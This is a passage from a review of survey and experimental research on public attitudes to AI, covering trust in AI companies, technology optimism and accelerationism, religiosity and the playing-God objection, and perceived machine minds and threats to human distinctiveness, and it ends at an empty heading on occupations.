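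Trust in companies is harder to assess than trust in government, because elections don't change who runs them. Democrats' confidence in AI companies fell between 2024 and 2026, and their worry about AI rose between 2025 and 2026. Either change may have caused the other. Democrats may also have reacted to the companies' closer relations with the Trump administration, which would have affected their trust before their worry. A panel study that measured both trust and worry could help separate these possibilities.

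## Technology optimism and support for faster development

People may like technology but distrust AI companies, or the reverse. General attitudes to technology correlate with views of AI, but some of the questions that measure these attitudes come close to asking about AI itself, so it is hard to tell how much the attitudes explain those views.

### Three attitudes that surveys mix together

Liking new technology, expecting it to solve social problems, and wanting its developers left unrestricted are separate attitudes. Someone who buys every new gadget may doubt that technology will reduce poverty. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases may also want it tested as strictly as drugs are. A voter who wants their country to stay ahead of China may favour fast development without being optimistic about AI.

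The techno-skepticism scale that O’Shaughnessy and colleagues used in their 2021 survey combines several ideas in four statements:

- "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies"
- new technologies are more about profits than about improving people's lives
- "I am worried about where all this technology is leading"
- "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable"

The statements cover personal discomfort, developers' motives and technology's direction, but not whether anyone should restrain developers. A high score therefore does not show that a respondent wants development restrained.

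People can be both optimistic and worried about AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots, and 70% agreed that they felt worried about the risks. At least 47% therefore agreed with both, though some of them may simply agree with most statements.

### Precaution, innovation and faith in science

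For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 American adults from a commercial panel in May 2024. The sample matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Respondents rated their concern about eight possible effects of AI from 1 to 7. Faked photos and audio in an election worried them most (average 5.3), closely followed by scams that trick people into giving up personal information. Robots caring for the elderly worried them least (4.0). The other items included job loss, over-policing and robots becoming conscious. No item mentioned human extinction, so the scale mainly measures concern about present harms.

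The survey also measured three broader attitudes:

- **Precaution:** whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications
- **Freedom to innovate:** whether "the innovators of Silicon Valley" should be free to innovate while planning for AI's side effects
- **Faith in science:** whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones

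Palm and colleagues call the last of these "trust in science", but the question is about what science achieves, not about whether scientists are honest or competent. It is closest to the expectation that technology will solve social problems.

The table shows how each predictor was related to three outcomes, all measured on seven-point scales, after controlling for the other predictors and for gender, race, education, income, party and religiosity.

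| Predictor | Concern | Support for developing AI | Benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution, per point | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| Freedom to innovate, per point | −0.17 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Faith in science, per point | −0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Has used an AI writing tool | −0.26 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

Someone who strongly agreed with the precaution statement scored about 1.3 points higher on concern than someone who strongly disagreed (0.22 points for each of the six steps between those answers). The gap between women and men was only 0.27 points, and neither Republicans nor Democrats differed significantly from other respondents.

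Precaution was related to concern but hardly at all to support for developing AI, so many people who want more care taken evidently still want the technology. Freedom to innovate was much more strongly related to support, with a difference of 2.3 points from one end of the scale to the other. But agreement with the freedom to innovate statement is a poor measure of wanting unrestrained development, because the statement also includes a duty to plan for side effects, and a fairly cautious person could agree with it.

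In the 2024 survey, people with more faith in science were less concerned about AI, whereas the University of Wisconsin-Madison survey found that people with high regard for science saw almost as much risk in AI as people with low regard. The wording may explain the difference, because respondents in the 2024 survey could answer that science creates new problems, which is already a judgement about risk.

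### The circularity objection

A predictor explains little if it measures much the same thing as the outcome. Suppose a survey asks people whether they worry about "where all this technology is leading" and then whether they worry about AI. Many will have AI in mind when they answer the first question, so the two answers will correlate partly because they express the same opinion. Even those who think of technology more broadly are giving an opinion on a category that includes AI.

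This objection applies only partly to O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, because their outcomes were perceived benefits and support for AI, not worry. It would apply fully to a study that used their scale to predict answers to Pew's question about concern. It applies even more strongly to two of the three attitudes in the 2024 survey, because the statements on precaution and innovation both mention AI. Saying that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI is close to saying that one is concerned about AI. The question on faith in science doesn't mention AI, so its coefficient is the most informative of the three.

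Researchers could test for circularity by asking about technologies that have nothing to do with computers. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues asked their respondents to weigh the risks and benefits of genetically modified food, nuclear power, coal-burning power plants, vaccines and synthetic biology. A researcher could average some of these answers into a measure of general attitude and fit an equation such as:

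worry about AI = *a* + *b*₁ × view of other technologies + *b*₂ × techno-skepticism + *b*₃ × background + error

If techno-skepticism is left out at first, a large *b*₁ would be good evidence of a general attitude, since an opinion about modified maize is not an opinion about chatbots. If *b*₁ were near zero and only techno-skepticism predicted worry, the techno-skepticism scale would probably be measuring opinions about AI and similar technologies. The choice of comparison technologies matters, though, because coal is not a new technology and views of vaccines have become political in the United States for separate reasons.

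A quicker check is to drop the two statements about danger and worry from the scale and see whether the remaining statements still predict views of AI. The belief that technology has become unmanageable is much closer to fear of AI than discomfort with new gadgets is.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured techno-skepticism before they mentioned AI, so that questions about AI could not influence the answers. This order can't stop respondents from thinking about AI unprompted, which has become more likely since the release of ChatGPT. A panel study would be a stronger test. If worry about AI grew faster over several years among techno-skeptics than among equally worried people who liked technology, then general attitudes toward technology would help predict people's later worry beyond their existing worry.

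### Does using AI reduce worry?

People who use AI usually view it more favourably. In the 2024 survey, having used a tool such as ChatGPT had a larger coefficient for support for development than gender, education or party. However, the published results do not include age among the controls, and younger people used chatbots more and, at that time, were less worried on Pew's general question. Some of the apparent effect of use may therefore be due to age.

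EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports that, among more than 1,500 American workers, those who did not use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs in general, and 18 points more likely to call it a threat to their own career. EIG, an economic think tank, suggests that using AI works as a kind of exposure therapy because it shows people what AI can't do. But the survey took place at a single point in time, so the results are equally consistent with worried people avoiding AI.

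There is some evidence that people with negative views of AI avoid using it. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) compared students at an elite American college by the tone of their written comments on AI. Between 69% and 85% of students who wrote negative comments used AI for academic work, compared with 87% to 100% of those who wrote positive ones. But the students were explaining what had influenced their own use, so those who had decided against AI naturally wrote more negatively.

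An experiment can separate the two explanations. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. All of them improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two texts were and answered questions about a complex passage. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT for these tasks and told the rest not to.

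People encouraged to use it were afterwards 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial to people like them and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses. So using it can reduce worry, at least for an hour or so. Haslberger and colleagues asked these questions straight after the tasks, and everyone in the sample had already been willing to open an account, so the effect might not last or extend to people who want nothing to do with AI.

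The same experiment found no effect on whether people expected to lose their job to technology. That makes it less likely that using AI explains the 18-point career gap in the American survey, and more likely that the gap reflects who chooses to use AI or has a job that calls for it. The comparison is loose, since half an hour with ChatGPT in 2023 is much less exposure than months of use at work.

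Regular use may even make people more anxious about their jobs. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* reports on four waves of Gallup surveys of American workers between 2023 and early 2026. Those who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that their job would be eliminated within five years. The gap was at most 6.7 points, because few workers in either group thought this very likely. Makridis also found more fear in occupations where AI can do a larger share of the tasks. If people in those occupations use AI more, the occupation could explain both the use and the fear.

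The two American results are easier to reconcile than they look, because they measure different fears and compare different groups. One compares users with non-users, and the other compares frequent with occasional users. *Substance or Spectacle?*, an analysis of Pew data, found that heavy and light users were about equally worried about AI's effect on workers in general, but more heavy users extended this worry to themselves. People who use AI may learn both that it is less alien than they supposed and that it can do their work.

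Studies that follow the same people over time show a less consistent pattern. *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* summarises a 2025 study by Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, in which people who had tried ChatGPT were more likely to go from undecided to seeing benefits in medical AI. But scepticism grew in the sample as a whole. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people reported more dependence on AI after just over a year, while their positive and negative attitudes both weakened. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI use caused either change, but familiarity may weaken strong feelings of both kinds.

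National trends also count against the idea that using AI simply reassures people. Chatbots went from a novelty to an everyday tool between 2023 and 2026, yet the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI stayed at about half, and McClain and Park found that young adults' concern was still rising. Bad news about AI could have cancelled out a reassuring effect of use, but any such effect was clearly too weak to lower concern overall.

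People's experience with AI is also related to their support for some uses of it. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) found in American samples from 2018 and 2020 that people familiar with AI were more supportive of self-driving vehicles, robotic surgery and automated cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment by Margalit and Raviv in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Being managed by an algorithm affected workers' job satisfaction and performance but not their views on using AI in public policy.

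### Accelerationism

Accelerationists want AI development to go faster, with as few restraints as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen set out a version of this view in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), which treats technology as the main source of human progress and argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. The manifesto lists the precautionary principle and "existential risk" among the ideas it opposes. An online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, adds an argument from physics that life and intelligence spread by capturing more energy, and that people should help this process along instead of trying to control it. Both positions go beyond optimism about how AI will turn out, because they also oppose slowing it down as a precaution.

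Support for developing AI is much too broad a measure of support for developing it faster. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports responses to a question asked in 82 weekly surveys of Americans from 2020 to 2022, and average support never fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale. But people who support AI development may want it to proceed slowly and under strict rules.

A question about the pace of AI development comes closer to measuring support for faster development. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in the 2023 AIMS survey, 48.9% of Americans thought AI development was too fast, 30.0% thought its pace was fine, only 2.5% thought it was too slow, and 18.6% were not sure. The 2.5% is an imperfect count of accelerationists, because an accelerationist might be content with the current pace, and someone impatient for better medical AI might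 answer "too slow" while supporting regulation.

A group this small can explain very little of the variation in public opinion. If half the public were worried about AI and none of the 2.5% were, the correlation between belonging to the group and being worried would be only −0.16, which would explain about 2.6% of the variance. A survey of 1,100 people would also include fewer than 30 members of the group, too few to compare reliably with other optimists.

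The 2024 survey provides tentative evidence that accelerationism predicts AI views beyond what optimism predicts. Among people with equal faith in science, those who wanted more freedom for Silicon Valley were less concerned about AI and more supportive of developing it. But the survey statement about Silicon Valley mentions AI, so the result is partly circular. The statement also includes planning for side effects, so the result is weak evidence about people who reject restraint altogether. A better test would separately measure views on the pace of development, legal limits and expected benefits, then compare accelerationists with others who expect equally large benefits.

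## Religious belief and the objection to playing God

Some religious and some secular people think humans should not create minds at all. In large surveys, people who are more religious view AI slightly less favourably, but religion explains less than 1% of the variation in opinion. Religious Americans also ask chatbots for moral advice more often than other Americans do, so they do not simply distrust AI.

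### What "religious" can mean

Surveys usually measure religion by affiliation, such as Catholic or Muslim, or by strength of practice, such as how often a person prays or attends services. Affiliation suggests which leaders and teachings a person hears about, but many people who call themselves Christian rarely go to church. Regular churchgoers hear more about what their clergy think of AI, and they may have more to lose if chatbots take over some of the clergy's work.

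A few studies ask about particular beliefs instead, such as the belief that God made humans in his own image and so gave them a status no machine can have. The Adventist Trans-European Division's *God, Humanity and AI* uses this belief to criticise the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. It links that pursuit to transhumanism, the movement to improve on human nature with technology, and asks why anyone who rejects the image of God would put humans first. The same belief could also make people calmer about AI. Someone sure that only God can create a mind has no reason to expect a conscious machine, and may not feel that AI threatens human uniqueness.

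The moral objection to playing God is that some acts are not for humans to perform. *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?* distinguishes at least three versions. In the openly religious version, humans who create life usurp the role of a god, which is wrong whatever the consequences. This objection differs from worry about safety, because a person who holds it could expect artificial minds to be perfectly safe and still condemn anyone who makes them.

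People can object to playing God without believing in God. According to *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals*, critics usually mean the objection as a secular warning against human arrogance, and some theologians accept genetic engineering because they believe God made humans to be co-creators. *Public attitudes to potential synthetic cells applications* notes that secular critics of synthetic biology are more likely than theologians to use the argument.

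Belief in God could lower worry about AI in at least two ways. People who trust God to protect humanity may find human extinction hard to imagine, though nobody appears to have tested this. People who see humans as small and fallible may also be more willing to take advice from something that isn't human, and psychologists have tested this idea in experiments.

### Religiosity and opinions of AI

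*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) contains the largest comparison. The paper mainly studies whether robots and AI weaken religion, but its *Supplemental Information* also analyses opinions of AI in two Pew surveys. In the first, the survey of 20 economies from 2019 and 2020 that Rice and Wu used to study trust, people who considered religion more important were slightly less likely to call AI and robots good for society (a correlation of −0.08). In the second, a 2017 survey of 4,135 Americans, people who attended religious services more often were slightly less enthusiastic about computers and robots doing most human work (−0.09). These correlations explain 0.6% and 0.8% of the variance.

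The American relationship persisted after controls for age, gender, education and political orientation. The control for political orientation matters because religious Americans are more likely to be Republicans, so a party difference could otherwise be mistaken for a religious one or hide one.

Religious people were not wary of all new technology. In the international survey, religiosity had almost no relationship with views of space travel or science once the analysis included views of AI.

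More recently, *God or the Machine?* (2026) also found that more religious people had more negative attitudes towards AI in two surveys. One measured anxiety about AI among a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and the other measured how threatening AI seemed to 411 religious Americans. The American survey also tested three possible explanations: moral progressivism, belief that God created humans in his image, and aversion to playing God. The paper cautiously concludes that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may help to explain the relationship. Since everyone in the American sample was religious, that survey doesn't show how believers differ from atheists.

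Surveys of churchgoers are harder to interpret. Lifeway Research (2026) surveyed 1,200 American Protestant churchgoers in September 2025 and found that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. Christianity Today (2026) reports that the figure was 67% among those with evangelical beliefs and 55% among the rest, and that Baptists (62%) were more likely to be concerned than Methodists (48%). These comparisons don't control for age, education or politics. The question is also narrow, because a churchgoer may dislike computer-written sermons without fearing that AI will cause unemployment or escape human control.

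Religious affiliation alone may be a poor guide to how people feel about AI. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate emotions, slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers had the most varied and most intense emotions. An average for non-believers would therefore combine people with very different reactions.

### Moral advice from a chatbot

Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found that more religious Americans sought moral advice from chatbots more often, which suggests that religion doesn't simply make people distrust AI. They ran two surveys, in March and September 2025, with 348 and 347 participants. Both asked how often people prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from a chatbot, on seven-point scales from "never" to "once a day or more".

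The correlation between religious practice and seeking moral advice from AI was 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second, equivalent to about 10% of the variance. After controls for age, education, income, social status and political orientation, each additional point of religious practice was associated with 0.30 points more advice-seeking in both surveys.

Religious people also sought more moral advice from 13 other sources that were neither religious nor AI. This general habit accounted for about 70% of the relationship in the first survey and 45% in the second. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on morality accounted for roughly another fifth in each, although in the second survey religious practice no longer predicted that belief after controls. Belief in objective moral truth explained almost none of the relationship. A shortage of other advisers doesn't explain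 it either, because the relationship was stronger among people with better access to them.

The shared answer scale may have inflated these results, because someone who tends to choose high frequencies would appear to pray often, consult many people and consult chatbots often.

*How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, a study of Poland and the United Kingdom, also links higher religiosity to more trust in AI. This may differ from Jackson and colleagues' findings because the studies measured different outcomes. A person can find a chatbot useful and still think that AI is bad for society. Christians surveyed by Barna, a firm that studies American religious life, seem to hold both views. According to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*, they said they trusted AI with their spiritual growth, but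 large majorities worried that it would misinterpret scripture, replace God or undermine spiritual leaders.

### Do thoughts of God make people more accepting of AI?

Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, tested whether reminding people of God makes them more willing to take advice from AI. Their eight experiments, with 2,462 participants in total, covered choices ranging from entertainment and food to mutual funds and dental procedures. Participants who were reminded of God relied less on human recommendations and were more willing to consider recommendations from AI.

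Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes and so makes human advice less attractive. They also considered whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious, as God does, but found no support for this. Data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of automated financial advisers fitted their account, though such data can't rule out other differences between religious and non-religious people as the explanation.

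Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely repeated the five experiments that Karataş and Cutright had run online and found no statistically significant effect. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a database of replications, gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the five. In *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), Karataş and Cutright wrote that the effect might depend on how well participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI.

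Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not explain why their results differed. Even so, the effect disappeared when they used almost the same procedure, so it is not a good basis for predicting how believers will respond to AI. The original result also concerned advice on everyday choices, so it would have been weak evidence about fear of AI even if it had replicated.

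### The playing-God scale

Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, built a scale to measure the moral objection. Respondents indicate on a six-point scale how far they agree with seven statements, and the average is their score. In paraphrase, the statements are:

- it bothers me when humans take on God's role
- playing God is morally wrong
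- a higher power should control some situations
- humans should be free to intervene in everything, even where God plays a role (scored in reverse)
- God should make decisions about life and death
- a non-human authority should govern some areas of life
- some matters are beyond human influence

The answers were highly consistent (alpha about 0.91). In an experiment with 494 Americans, people who scored higher judged two medical procedures less acceptable (standardised coefficient −0.48 for each). Among 304 others, higher scorers wanted to give less money to the National Science Foundation, the American agency that funds basic research (−0.30), but more to the Department of Defense (0.21), so they weren't against everything the government does.

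Waytz and Young had 365 Americans rate four practices, including military drones that fire missiles autonomously. The drones were the closest topic to AI in their studies, as they didn't ask about AI in general. The more someone saw the drones as playing God, the less morally acceptable they found them (a correlation of −0.25). The correlation was stronger for genetically modified organisms (−0.45) and childhood vaccines (−0.43), and weaker for technologies that cause global warming (−0.17).

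Novelty also affected these judgements. In one experiment, 494 participants read about an established procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced them. They thought the new procedure involved slightly more playing God (3.36 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and was slightly less acceptable. In another experiment, people who first wrote about a time when they or someone else had played God rated scientific practices about 0.2 points more acceptable than people who wrote about cooking a meal. If people judge AI the same way, the objection may weaken as they get used to it.

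Waytz and Young argue that aversion to playing God is distinct from religiosity, but their evidence is mixed. They found no relationship between the two in a pilot study and in the drone study, both of which came before the seven-statement scale. In other studies that did find a relationship, believers usually objected more. Religious belief and political ideology did not explain the result on science funding. But in a study of donations to a charity that promotes genetically modified rice, the scale no longer had a significant effect once they controlled for both.

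The wording is a bigger obstacle to measuring a secular objection. Five of the seven statements mention God or a higher power. An atheist who thinks it arrogant to create a mind would probably still disagree that God should decide matters of life and death, and so would get a low score. A scale for AI could instead include a statement that making a conscious machine would be wrong even if it were safe. Researchers could then compare believers and non-believers using wording that doesn't assume belief in God.

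Jackson and colleagues asked directly about AI, but only among religious people. In a study reported in their *Supplemental Information*, 498 participants rated AI, robotics and four other fields on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher AI and robotics together scored than each of the other fields on "playing God", and how much lower on compatibility with religion.

| Compared with | Higher on playing God | Lower on compatibility with religion |
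|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.44 | 1.38 |
| Biology | 0.58 | 1.07 |
| Chemistry | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.97 | 0.62 |

Participants saw AI and robotics as playing God more than any other field. But one of the three statements used to measure this was about whether a field involves agents with more than human abilities, and a person can agree with that without objecting to the field. Medicine scored highest of the four older fields on playing God and highest on compatibility with religion. Believers evidently don't reject a field just because it gives people unusual powers, perhaps because they approve of its purpose.

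### Whether AI makes people less religious

A correlation between religiosity and dislike of AI may arise because AI weakens religious belief. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people turn to God partly for practical help, such as healing or predicting events, and do so less once machines seem able to provide it. People who work with AI would then become less religious and more comfortable with it.

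Their evidence comes from five main studies. Across 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, religion's importance fell by about 3% a decade where industrial robots were common and hardly changed where they were rare. Comparisons among 110 American metropolitan areas gave a similar result. But industrial robots are a crude stand-in for AI, and places that install many of them differ from other places in ways that statistical controls may miss.

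The third study followed people in New Zealand over 11 years, with 69,021 taking part at least once. The researchers measured exposure to AI by how important programming was in a person's job. People one standard deviation above average on this measure had 45% lower odds of believing in God. Much of that difference may reflect who becomes a programmer. Among the 5,542 people who answered at least six times, belief was only slightly less likely when their own jobs involved more programming than usual (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference).

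Jackson and colleagues questioned 238 mostly Muslim employees over three weeks at an Indonesian factory that was introducing AI. Those who worked more with AI were later less religious, even controlling for their earlier religiosity (standardised coefficient of −0.19). In the fifth study, 1,400 people read about advances in either AI or other science, and those who read about AI reported 0.71 points less religious conviction. But participants rated how each advance affected their conviction, so the study measured their impression immediately after reading, not a lasting change in belief.

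This reverse effect probably can't explain the whole relationship between religiosity and views of AI, since few people in the 2017 and 2019–2020 surveys would have had much contact with AI at work. The five studies also don't measure worry. But they are a reason not to assume that a religious person's dislike of AI comes from religion.

### Religious leaders as cues

Believers may take cues from religious leaders they trust about what to think on an unfamiliar subject. The most prominent example is Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Zheng and colleagues also mention a 2025 Vatican warning against putting human artefacts in God's place and a 2026 warning from Leo against treating AI as an oracle. They did not test whether either warning affected anyone.

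Apart from a poll that tested a quotation from the Pope, no published study appears to have measured how religious leaders' statements affect worry about AI. Some findings give reason to expect a limited effect. Lifeway Research found that 42% of Protestant churchgoers would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI, but 43% disagreed. Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*, based partly on a survey of 1,514 American adults in November 2025, describes pastors as cautious and many Christians as quick to embrace AI. Believers can also object without waiting for their leaders. Zheng and colleagues describe an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days because of public backlash.

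Researchers could show Catholics the same warning about AI, attributed at random to the Pope, a scientist or nobody, and then ask how worried they are. To study the encyclical itself, researchers would need to question the same people before and after May 2026 and compare Catholics with Protestants of the same party. Without that comparison, they could mistake the growing worry among Democrats that year for an effect of the Pope's words.

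## Perceived machine minds and the threat to human distinctiveness

People who think that only God can create a mind have a religious reason to see humans as unique, but many non-believers also think that reason, creativity or feeling makes humans special. Machines that seem to have these qualities could worry people because a machine that can plan and act on its own may escape its owners' control. Such machines may also make being human feel less special by doing what only humans used to do, even if they harm nobody. Experiments, mostly on robots, give some support to both ideas, but there is little evidence that either explains much of why some people worry about AI and others don't.

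Psychologists call a danger to jobs, safety or resources a realistic threat, and a danger to people's sense of who they are an identity threat or symbolic threat. Distinctiveness threat, the feeling that machines blur or remove what sets humans apart, is a kind of identity threat. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator faces a realistic threat, while a retired painter who loses no money may still feel an identity threat on seeing what the generator can do. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) counts danger to human existence as a realistic threat, which puts fear of extinction in the same category as fear of job loss.

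### Agency and experience

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) studied what people mean when they say something has a mind. Visitors to a website compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked one question, such as which character was better able to feel pain, about all 78 possible pairs. 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys covering 18 mental capacities and six personal judgements.

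The researchers then looked for capacities that rose and fell together from one character to another, and found two dimensions:

- **Experience**, the capacity to feel, covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy
- **Agency**, the capacity to think and act, covers self-control, morality, memory, recognition of emotions, planning, communication and thought

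Together these accounted for 97% of the variation in the ratings. That figure is so high because it describes average ratings of very different characters, and it doesn't measure how much people disagree about a single robot.

Agency and experience were linked to different moral judgements. People thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.22 for experience). They also said it would pain them more to harm characters with more experience (0.85, compared with 0.26 for agency).

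According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated the robot Kismet's agency between that of a chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, but its capacity for experience at about the level of a dead person's. Later studies also found that people see more agency than experience in AI. Someone can therefore fear that a machine will pursue its own plans without believing that it is conscious.

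### Machines that act on their own

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) tested whether autonomy makes robots seem threatening. American participants watched a video of robots performing various tasks. The researchers presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands.

Participants who saw the supposedly autonomous robots rated robots in general as a greater realistic threat and a greater identity threat. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain these differences, but realistic threat was often the stronger explanation. This suggests that people dislike autonomous machines more for what the machines might do than for what they imply about humans.

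However, the experiment combined autonomy with disobedience. Telling people that a robot can ignore orders comes close to telling them that it is dangerous, so the result doesn't show that autonomy alone frightens people. A better test would include a robot that makes its own plans but always stops when told to.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* separated autonomy from sentience, the capacity to feel. Autonomy drove people's perception of harm. There was at best partial support for the prediction that an AI with both qualities would seem the most threatening. These results fit the idea that people worry more about what a machine can do than about what it can feel. The paper also suggests that beliefs about one AI's capacities may have little effect on policy preferences, so seeing more agency in AI may increase worry without increasing support for regulation.

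A machine that seems to have feelings can be unsettling. *I, Robot* (Müller, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people watched two digital characters respond to each other emotionally. The researchers told participants that the characters were controlled either by people or by computers, and that they were either scripted or autonomous. The characters seemed eeriest to people who thought they were watching autonomous AI.

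Grundke's dissertation at the University of Würzburg reports two online experiments in which 559 and 396 participants watched videos of a human harming a robot. Aversion to the robot came from its apparent incompetence, not from its mental capacities, which the researchers had varied. The experiments are a poor test of the fear of losing control, though, because a robot that can't protect itself seems unlikely to escape human control.

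### Robots that look human

The main experiments on distinctiveness threat concern appearance. *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, 2016) starts from social identity theory, which holds that people want their groups to be distinct from other groups. Group members often react harshly to impostors, such as a meat-eater who claims to be vegetarian, because impostors blur the group's boundary. A robot that could pass for a person might provoke a similar reaction.

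In the first of two studies, 182 people in Italy each looked at photographs of one of three types of robot. Mechanical robots did not resemble humans, humanoids had a roughly human shape but were obviously machines, and androids closely copied the human body. Participants rated four statements from 1 to 7: that the robot lessened the value of human existence, could damage relations between people, could easily be used for evil, and would soon control humans. In the second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three types. They also rated how much each type blurred the difference between humans and machines.

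| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to humans and their identity, first study | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Damage to humans and their identity, second study | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| Blurring of the human-machine distinction, second study | 1.73 | 2.72 | 4.47 |

Participants in the first study expected more damage to humanity from androids than from mechanical robots. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for research on AI attitudes. But even androids scored below the scale's midpoint of 4, so the average participant did not agree that they would damage humanity.

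In the first study, how human the robots looked statistically accounted for the differences in perceived damage, but how much experience people attributed to them did not. Ferrari and colleagues did not report the same test for agency, so the result doesn't rule out a fear of machines that plan. In the second study, ratings of how much a robot blurred the human-machine distinction partly accounted for the difference between robot types.

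The second study is weaker evidence of a causal chain than it appears. Participants rated blurring and damage in the same questionnaire, so someone who disliked androids might have agreed with every unflattering statement about them. The damage scale also mixes realistic threats (being used for evil and taking control) with an identity threat (lessening the value of human existence). Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge this and report a similar pattern for each of the four statements. The experiments therefore show that a very human appearance raises several fears at once, but not that identity threat exists without realistic threat.

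Müller and colleagues repeated the second study three times, with 55, 60 and 67 students, again mostly young women. The students rated androids 2.1 to 2.5 points higher than mechanical robots on perceived damage, and the result held with new photographs. The basic finding is therefore reliable, at least among students.

Their last two studies also asked how much agency and experience people saw in each type of robot. Across the three types and two studies, the correlation with perceived damage averaged about 0.26 for agency and 0.28 for experience, or roughly 7% of the variance for each. People who saw more mind in the robots therefore tended to perceive more damage, but agency was no better a predictor than experience, although it should be if people fear losing control. This may be partly because participants saw photographs, which give little indication of whether a robot can plan. Müller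 and colleagues suggest that participants may not have been able to imagine that the robots had minds.

These experiments compare robots, but a predictor of worry has to distinguish between people. Ferrari and colleagues cite an American study by MacDorman and Entezari in which people who thought of robots and humans as mutually exclusive categories found androids eerier and felt less warmth towards them. Ferrari and colleagues measured something similar, how highly their students thought of humanity, and found that it made no difference to the results, but with 51 participants they could have detected only a large difference.

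A human appearance has advantages too. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite earlier research in which people vandalised humanlike robots less and treated them less harshly than machine-like ones.

### Redefining what is human

People who feel that AI threatens their distinctiveness may respond by changing their idea of what makes humans special. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes research by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who noticed that people discussing AI's achievements often turned to what it still couldn't do.

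Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. AI shared ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a personality, being moral and having relationships, seemed distinctive to humans. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

About 800 people then read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Readers of the AI article rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than readers of the tree article did. Santoro and Monin called this the "AI Effect" and found it again when they merely told people that AI was improving.

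The researchers had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but people who read about AI still considered logic just as much a part of human nature. Their reaction was therefore milder than a full redefinition of human nature, since they only placed more weight on the attributes that machines lack.

The AI Effect doesn't show that people were afraid, because someone who has just read about computers that use language may think harder about love and morality out of curiosity. To link the effect to fear, researchers would have to show that people who feel more threatened by AI change their ratings more.

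Research on art comes closer to connecting beliefs about human uniqueness with reactions to AI. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, *Defending humankind* (2023) found that people liked the same artwork less, thought it less creative and felt less awe when a label attributed it to AI instead of a human. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. However, these reactions to artwork are very different from fear of AI itself.

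Contact with humanlike AI could also make humans seem less special. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes a theory that people who meet an AI with humanlike emotions mentally place it closer to humans, and that this lowers their view of real humans because AI still seems to have less of a mind. A person who reacts this way might not defend human uniqueness.

### Fear of AI in six occupations

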